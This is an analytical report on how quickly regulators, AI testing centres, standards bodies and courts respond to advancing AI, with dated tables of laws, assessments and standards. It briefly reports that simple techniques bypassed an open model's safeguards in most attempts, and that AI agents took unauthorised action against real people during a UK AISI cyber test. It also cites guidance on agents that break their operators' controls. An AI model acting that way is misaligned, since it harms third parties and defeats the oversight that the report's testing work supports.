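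Many governments had to pass a national law before they could name an authority, so implementing one law had to wait for up to 27 others. Germany's cabinet adopted its draft in February 2026, but by June neither chamber of parliament had passed it, and in Poland only the lower house had voted. Some countries also divided the work among many bodies. Ireland gave it to 15 existing ones, which uses their expertise but requires coordination. *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that officials blame differing national structures and limited capacity, and see no quick solution.

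All 27 EU member states had designated the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act. This took little effort, since it mostly meant listing existing bodies, and it does not show that any of them has inspected anything. The high-risk systems they are supposed to look into do not have to comply until December 2027.

The Omnibus moves some work to Brussels by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A national authority that wants action on such a system must ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act. At current doubling times, capability roughly doubles in that period, before an investigation has begun. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast developments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter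 #112*).

### Changing the rules without a new law

Lawmakers foresaw some of this and gave the Commission quicker tools. It can amend the list of high-risk uses, or the compute threshold for systemic risk, through a delegated act. It must first consult experts from the member states (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024, *Responsibilities of the Member States*). Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Even an uncontested act therefore takes a few months on top of the drafting.

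The delegated acts for which the Omnibus sets dates are still to come. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product safety law overlaps with the AI Act, and by 2 August 2028 requirements for AI in machinery must apply under separate legislation. Both address overlaps between laws rather than new AI capabilities. Delegated acts also cannot add to the list of banned practices, so the ban on nudification apps needed a full legislative procedure.

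Guidelines are easier to issue because they interpret the law without changing it, and member states can ask for updates. The Commission has issued them repeatedly, though often late. It published guidelines on the first eight bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, and iubenda's *AI Omnibus adopted* (2026) reports that a consultation on them was open until 23 July. Companies still preparing for the original August date would have had about ten days between the end of the consultation and the start of their duties.

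A revision of the Code of Practice could be the most useful of the three for keeping up with models, because the Code covers how providers test for and reduce systemic risks. The Omnibus removed one step, the Commission's formal approval of a code through an implementing act, and providers can rely on a code once it has been found adequate. But the experts, who started in September 2024, took more than nine months to write the first version. If a revision took as long, the models would go through more than two doublings in the meantime. Some of that time goes to consulting a thousand stakeholders, which makes it harder for a few companies to write their own rules.

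### China, California and New York

Other governments have been faster, at least from the first published text to the first duties.

| Rules | First text | Adoption | Duties apply | Months from first text to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
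| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 |

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments for a month and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July. No legislature had to vote, and the regulator could build on its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. The consultation, though short, led to an exemption for research and for products that companies do not offer to the public. A faster procedure gives critics less time to find mistakes, and the word "interim" suggests that the agencies expected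 to revise the rules.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover much less than the AI Act. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) summarises both as requiring the largest developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. The twelve-month figure for SB 53 is misleading in two ways. The bill's January text dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing, and the duty to publish frameworks was added only in July 2025, so that part took about six months. But California had already argued about a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction gives almost 23 months. A table of adopted laws makes legislatures look quicker than they are because it leaves out earlier failed attempts.

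The reporting duties may matter more for speed than the adoption dates. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the RAISE Act allows 72 hours. These deadlines cap only part of the detection lag, because they run from when the company discovers the incident. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, though the legislature would have to pass any change.

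Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that states have acted faster than the federal government, but warn against relying on patches. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to new technologies, and that each patch makes the next one harder. They want Congress to create an expert agency. A new agency would probably lengthen the lag at first and shorten it later, if it could make rules.

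### A regulator with broad powers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks, insurers and other financial firms, already has such powers. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, nevertheless told an industry audience on 24 June 2026 that "Legislation will never keep up." In the speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), he argued that some areas still need detailed rules, but that in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore".

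Rathi's example of a slow law comes from credit regulation. "Buy now, pay later" loans took about six years to come under the FCA's authority, but the agency "did not wait six years to intervene". In February 2022 it used general consumer law to get four lenders to change unfair contract terms. An agency with broad powers can therefore change what firms do before a specific law takes effect. The AI Act's authorities have fewer such options where their powers begin only on fixed dates.

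On AI, the speech mostly describes plans. The FCA is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day, and it runs test environments where firms can try out AI products. The monitoring could shorten the detection lag, and the test environments could help with assessment because staff see products before customers do. A speech by the agency's head is good evidence of its plans but only weakly supports the conclusion that its supervisors now work differently. Broad powers also make it harder for firms to know in advance what the regulator will accept.

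### What happened to model releases

Release dates are more direct evidence of what companies do than statutes are, because companies affected by a rule may release models later where it applies. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each release in the EU and the UK with the US release and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

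Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK never waited for the most capable model of the day, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through its programming interface from the start.

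GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a lack of computing power or language support. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. This is little evidence about the Act's eventual effect, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

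The study's attributions rely on public statements by companies and journalists, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame the regulator. The study also misses cases where a company changed a model to comply with European law and then released it everywhere on the same day, although such a change would be the strongest sign that a rule had worked. A late release doesn't improve oversight by itself, since the 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus would have helped a regulator only if somebody had used the time to examine the model.

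Still, the finding that data protection law mattered most fits the FCA's experience with lenders. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since 2018 and does not mention chatbots. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. It took five months from ChatGPT's release to the restored service, compared with 32 months for the AI Act's duties on the same kind of model. The authority could act quickly because it already had the powers and staff it needed, but the regulation covers personal data and offers little protection against a model that helps someone write malware.

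Delays have become rarer. For the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that companies had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. Its researchers suggest that companies have become better at compliance and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies. They now think US national security policy may be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, because US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

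## Government testing centres: days from release to assessment

Government testing centres do not make rules, so they skip most of the steps that slowed the AI Act. Two of them are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both centres date their assessments, so readers can count the days from a model's release to its published assessment.

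### From release to published assessment

| Model | Assessed by | Release | Assessment published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | 7 April 2026 (announced) | the following week | about 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | not given | 1 May 2026 | unknown |
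| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | both | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | about 14 |

CAISI's three solo assessments with exact dates took 36, 31 and 34 days, so the centre hardly got faster in ten months. At a doubling time of four months, the best models improve by a factor of about 1.2 in a month, so these reports were still fairly current when published. The first row makes CAISI look slightly faster than it was. *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (Werner, 2025) dates CAISI's first evaluation of this kind to 30 September. That evaluation covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3.1 was the newest of them, while R1 had been out for more than eight months.

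Testing takes up only part of the time between a model's release and the publication of its assessment. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, but CAISI (2026) did not put it on its website until 17 July. More than a quarter of the 31-day delay therefore came after the centre had finished the work.

Among models with an exact time from release to assessment, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the shortest. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published their joint report four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, when a warning could still have made a difference. But their assessment was narrower than CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used nine benchmarks in five fields. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the centres ran only a selection of hacking tests, and their overall cyber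 score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. It published its results on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). That was 77 days after the model's release and 43 days after CAISI published. Two institutions can evidently differ by a factor of two in how long they take to publish on the same model, though the Japanese institute may have started later or tested more.

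Publication dates are a poor guide to when officials first learn about a closed model, because companies sometimes give the centres early access. UK AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. According to UK AISI's list of posts, the public reports came 13 and 28 days after release. A year later, the institute published results for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 two days after the model's launch. A first report may also leave out the most important result. UK AISI published one test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, and published the model's results on the institute's hardest simulated network nine weeks later.

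The table also leaves out all models that nobody assessed. UK AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, while Epoch AI lists 60 models from 2025 alone. Many of those are minor variants that hardly need a government test, but averaging only published reports still makes the centres look faster than they are across all models.

### Permission to test

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). So CAISI needed nobody's consent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it could choose the tests. It ran the model on cloud computers and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, using some non-public tests, put the gap at about eight months.

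A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls. A testing centre could buy access as any customer does, but the public version refuses many requests for help with hacking or biology, so the centre would mostly be measuring the safeguards. To measure the model's capabilities, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can provide. CAISSI obtains such access through "voluntary agreements" (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). UK AISI also describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could end it.

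Centres can test open-weight models without asking the developer for access, but these models are less capable than the leading closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for GLM-5.3. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that open-weight models can complete tasks about a third to a half as long as those closed models can.

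Open-weight models still deserve the attention because no one can recall them, and CAISI notes that users who run them on their own can get around any safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. It also compares the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced 129 days before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's maker, and Barry's estimate puts the model level with the closed models of early 2026, slightly before Mythos Preview. By either comparison, a test of a closed model also forecasts what anyone will be able to download some months later, so UK AISI's April report gave governments at least four months' notice.

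### How quickly the tests wear out

UK AISI measures AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks. It publicly described the first two networks in February or March 2026, after testing seven models on them. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps.

In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was also the first model to beat the second network, a simulated industrial control system. By 23 July, little more than three months after the first completion, four closed models had completed The Last Ones, and Kimi K3, which was soon to be downloadable, had done so once in ten attempts.

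UK AISI meanwhile built harder networks with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to build (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra had beaten Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. UK AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026).

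Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability since the spring, but much weaker evidence that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

Both models succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so UK AISI cannot use their success rates to tell which is stronger. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above 78%, and eleven in eleven with any rate above 76%. Success rates on this network will not separate better models either, although time and cost still might. UK AISI may have to build another network before it can measure how much stronger the next model is, and the time spent building it would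 add to the assessment lag.

How hard would the next one have to be? Suppose that a test takes B months to build and should remain useful for another U months, while the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every T months. The builders then have to aim at tasks

2^((B + U)/T)

times as long as those that today's models can manage. Take B = 5, as for Zero Energy, and U = 12. In November 2025 UK AISI put the doubling time for hacking tasks at eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With T = 8, the factor is 4.4. With T = 4.7 it is 12. A team that planned with the older estimate would have built a test almost three times too easy, and the institute has since found that the newest models exceed even its February trend. Length is only one of the things that make a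 network hard to attack, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that test builders have to aim well beyond what current models can do.

### What CAISSI stopped publishing

The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026), but the centre's own record is more mixed.

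In November 2025 CAISI measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that the model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The published summaries for the later models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results. Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about the missing results in a letter on 13 August, described in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. His complaint covered only propaganda and censorship, not all research.

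Assessments of Chinese models continued for longer. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd called for the centre to resume publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report appeared 17 days later, followed by those on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NIST's listing shows no model assessment after 17 September, 52 days before the Associated Press story came out. The assessments may have stopped, but the gap alone doesn't prove it, because 140 days had earlier passed between the centre's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The listing also shows two guidance documents newer than the last assessment, one of them a draft open for comment until February 2027.

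The centre's last listed report on an American model is the joint test of o1 from the end of 2024. Since September 2025 the centre has publicly assessed only Chinese models, using American ones only for comparison. It may well be testing American models and passing the results to officials privately, but outsiders have little means of checking. In early November the White House's cyber office declined to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Private testing can give officials results soon after a model's release, but a state regulator or a hospital's security team still has to wait for somebody else to test the same model.

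### Speed without binding force

These centres are arguably the fastest learners in government. The European Parliament took six and a half months after ChatGPT's release to settle its position on such models, whereas UK AISI published results on Mythos Preview in about a week. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government says the institute "is already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before their systems are widely used. A company that strengthens a safeguard before launch because of a government test has changed its practice in response to evidence, without a law requiring it. However, the government's praise for its own institute is weak evidence of how often this happens.

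Critics reply that nobody has to act on what the centres find. The Associated Press story contrasts CAISSI with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards. CAISSI can only help industry write voluntary standards. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The advice came within a day, but companies can ignore it without breaking any rule.

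The critics are right about the total lag, because the decision still lies with a company, a minister or a legislature. The clearest dated change of practice was at UK AISI, where the testers were also the people who had to change. Civil Service World reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests on 28 July. By 1 October, 65 days later, the institute had tightened the security of its testing.

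Giving the findings legal force could slow testing. A developer that risked a ban would have more reason to dispute the tests and less reason to hand over a version without safeguards, and an agency that expected to defend its findings in court would probably spend longer checking them. The EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale since August 2026, so the dates of its first evaluations will give some idea of how much legal force slows testing.

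## Standards bodies: the dated record

A testing centre can publish its findings within weeks because few people have to agree on them. Technical standards need the agreement of many organisations, and the AI Act relies heavily on them. For example, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and keep logs, but leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it is then up to the authorities to prove otherwise. Without a standard, providers have the same duties but each has to work out how to meet them, so late standards lengthen the law's implementation lag.

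### How a consensus standard is made

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission. The table compares the usual length of each stage with the record of EN 18286, a quality management standard and the first that JTC 21 completed for the AI Act.

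| Stage | What happens | Usual time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and proposal | The Commission asks for a standard and the committee takes on the project | A few months | Request in May 2023 |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | One to two years | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | 12 weeks | From 30 October 2025 |
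| Revision and formal vote | The working group answers the comments and national bodies vote again | Some months, then 8 weeks | Vote closed 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | Weeks | July 2026 |
| Citation in law | The Commission checks the text against the Act and cites it | A few months | 14 October 2026 |

ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, develop international standards in similar stages. Their committees also circulate a committee draft among members, usually for 8 to 16 weeks, before the enquiry. ISO plans for its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months.

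EN 18286 took almost 41 months from request to citation, and 29 of those months passed before the public enquiry opened. Most of the time went into producing a draft that was ready for the comment periods and votes, which are the most visible part of the procedure.

### JTC 21 misses its deadline

The Commission's request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In May 2023 the European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the AI Act, and final approval was a year away, so the experts were drafting standards for a law whose text could still change. The Commission later had to revise its request to match the final Act, a plan that *Standardisation request AI Act* traces to the Commission's 2024 work programme. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), published five weeks before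 the deadline, contains interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing. These organisations were preparing for standards that were still drafts.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, JTC 21 could skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

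Skipping an eight-week vote would have saved less than 5% of the time EN 18286 took, so most of the time saved has to come from the small drafting group. EN 18286 is weak evidence that the group works, because it was probably not one of the six drafts. It was about to go to enquiry when the boards met.

The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* shows that the enquiry opened 50 days late and forecasts publication for 31 January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026, six months ahead of that forecast and three days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October, ten weeks after the original deadline of 2 August. By then the Omnibus had postponed the rules to December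 2027, and its recitals give the late standards as one reason.

Other standards are further behind. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went to enquiry the same month, 253 days after its due date. Its entry lists a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, just after the target. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long from enquiry to citation as EN 18286 did, the Official Journal will cite it in mid-April 2027. Providers of stand-alone systems would then have between seven and eight months to adapt before the rules apply.

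The Omnibus also adds to the committee's work. In its recitals, the European Union calls for further standards for products covered by both the AI Act and an older product safety law. These should build on the cited AI standards, so they have to wait for that first set, and many of the same people will probably write both.

### Who does the drafting

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft. Organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses also take part, and the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The balance of participants is disputed, and a complaint reached the European Ombudsman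 after an exchange with the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the diversity of its experts.

The committee does not pay these experts. Most have another job and take part on their employer's time or their own. This favours large companies, which can spare staff for years of meetings. The Commission offers some help through the StandICT programme, which has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards of all kinds, an average of roughly €7,800 each. That covers perhaps a few weeks of a specialist's time.

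Standards work is slowed by how little time volunteers have. If an enquiry brings in 1,000 comments and the working group spends five minutes on each, the discussion takes 83 hours, or roughly 14 months at six hours of meetings a month. More members could share the writing, but they would not shorten the discussion, because everyone has to agree, and their organisations would send comments of their own. This may be why the boards chose a smaller group and postponed the comments. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

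### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework

ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. Work on it began before ChatGPT, and auditors can certify that organisations meet it. CEN can adopt an ISO standard in full, which might have saved JTC 21 much of its drafting. The Commission decided against this because the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires. For example, the Act demands a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, and BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) finds no equivalent in 42001. The European standard came 31 months after the international one. An annex shows how the two correspond, so a company that already uses 42001 does not have to start again.

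ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first review of 42001 is due by the end of 2028. Five years would be far too long for a test of hacking ability, but it is less of a problem for a standard about who in a company is responsible for what.

Staff at NIST, the US standards agency, consult the public on its voluntary guidance and then decide on the text themselves, without a vote of national bodies. In January 2021 Congress ordered NIST to write an AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT was released. In October 2023 Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion "profile" for generative AI, and the agency published it on the last day allowed. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions for each.

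NIST's profile came 20 months after ChatGPT, compared with more than 46 months for the citation of EN 18286, counting from the same date. NIST could work faster because it added a supplement without changing its framework. Both NIST documents are voluntary, however, while the European standard has a legal effect.

NIST has been slower to revise the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. Eight months later, in a presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as upcoming. Even once made, these deletions would not count as institutional learning, because they respond to a change of government.

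### How often NIST revises its incident guide

NIST's SP 800-61, a guide to handling computer security incidents, is old enough to show how often an agency revises an established document.

| Edition | Published | Months since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | January 2004 | – |
| Revision 1 | March 2008 | 50 |
| Revision 2 | August 2012 | 53 |
| Revision 3 | April 2025 | 152 |

The average interval between editions is seven years, and the last was almost thirteen. Much of the advice (prepare, keep evidence, restore from clean backups) goes out of date slowly, so a long interval does not prove that it was bad. But cloud computing and ransomware transformed the field between the last two editions.

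The next update is supposed to cover AI. The Action Plan asked for AI to be part of incident response, and in May 2026 NIST held a workshop on it with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, presented two planned lines of work there, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which real incidents would justify new guidance. That is a sensible question for a guide meant for every organisation's response team. The workshop report appeared on 2 November, almost six months later, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the update of SP 800-61 as future work. (By that autumn NIST's documents used "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones had "AI".)

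NIST, NSA and CISA produced a narrower document much faster, publishing it on 16 October 2026, about three months after an AI-related breach in July. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or controls. It recommends restricting agents to an approved list of network connections, building ways to stop them quickly, and notifying the government after an incident.

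Preparation took longer than three months, since the May workshop had already covered malfunctions and the Action Plan was 15 months old. The agencies also built on existing work, including the 2025 edition of SP 800-61, and left the scoring of incident severity for later. Even so, NIST can evidently produce guidance in months when the audience is small and the need is obvious. The publication date does not show whether AI companies changed how they contain their agents.

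### A comment period measured in models

On 24 November 2026 NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), on measuring "uplift", which is how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Such studies matter most for dangerous tasks, such as planning a biological attack. The draft is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027.

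On Epoch AI's list, record-setting models arrived 53 days apart on average, so one or two more are likely before the comments close. At the 2026 pace of nearly eight releases a month, developers will release about 23 models of all kinds in that time. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow to about 1.7 times its current level by the time the comments close.

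This does limited damage to the guide, because its advice on comparison groups and sample sizes applies to any model, although its examples and suggested tasks will date. A larger delay may follow, because NIST sometimes needs a second draft. For example, NIST released its guidelines on the misuse of advanced models for comment in July 2024 and again in January 2025.

NIST sometimes allows less than 90 days for comments. It published a draft on attacks against machine learning systems on 9 November and set the comment deadline at 18 December, 39 days later (NIST, 2026). Earlier editions of that document came out in January 2024 and March 2025, and the new draft focuses on attacks against AI agents. Revising established guidance as the technology changes is closer to institutional learning than publishing a first edition. NIST is also trying to speed up other standards bodies by giving them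 early drafts to work from.

### What slow consensus buys

CEN and CENELEC defend their procedure as a balance between timely delivery and "inclusiveness, transparency, and consensus". Legitimacy matters especially for harmonised standards, which in practice determine what many companies must do. As with the Code of Practice, open consultation makes it harder for a few firms to write their own rules.

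Consensus also brings formal adoption. According to the notice in CEN's *EN 18286*, members must give a European standard the status of a national standard without altering it, so one approval covers 34 countries. It is much less certain how many companies will use the standard or whether their systems will be safer. A recent NIST publication only outlines how one might evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals.

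How much harm a delay does depends on the standard's subject. EN 18286 covers responsibilities, documentation and monitoring after sale, and its requirements would be much the same whether drafters had GPT-4 or its latest successor in mind. For this kind of standard, it is probably worth taking an extra year to reach broad agreement.

The cybersecurity draft will go out of date faster. Its section on threats to generative models takes up about one page of more than fifty. The drafters partly allowed for change by letting a provider use alternative measures that it can justify where a listed technique is not reasonably attainable, but new kinds of attack will still require a new edition. For this standard, publishing first and dealing with comments in the next version seems a reasonable compromise. JTC 21 is to start on that version immediately after publication, but the boards' announcement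 gives no date for finishing it.

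## Courts: the dated record

Judges have to wait for somebody to sue, whereas standards committees choose their projects and testing centres choose which models to test. In US federal courts, the person suing must have suffered a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A court's detection lag therefore includes the time a victim needs to connect the harm to an AI system and find a lawyer.

Courts also miss problems that nobody raises. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence heard about it because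 one judge mentioned it in a survey. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, but an AI fake could get through in the same way.

Courts can spread what they learn in three ways, and the ways that reach more courts take longer. A trial ruling can come within a year of filing, but it binds only the parties, so other judges can disagree with it. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled on how Anthropic had used books to train its models. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, another judge in the same court criticised the first judge's reasoning. An appeal ruling can take another year or two, and trial courts in that region must then follow it. A change in the federal court rules takes several years and applies to every federal court, whatever the case is about.

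### Six cases

Four of the best-known AI cases are about copyright. The publisher Thomson Reuters, the picture agency Getty Images, the New York Times and a group of book authors each sued a company for copying their work to build an AI product. In two others, Garcia and Raine, parents sued after their teenage sons had long conversations with chatbots and died by suicide.

| Case | Filed | First substantive ruling | Ruling on the main question | Appeal or later step |
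|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | March 2021 | February 2025 | Appeal court agreed, September 2026 |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | December 2023 | November 2025 | Judge allowed an appeal on one point, December 2025 |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | None by January 2026 | Judge upheld an order to hand over chat logs, January 2026 |
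| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | June 2025 | June 2025 | Settled, September 2025 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | May 2025 | None | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | None in 2025 | None in 2025 | OpenAI filed its defence, November 2025 |

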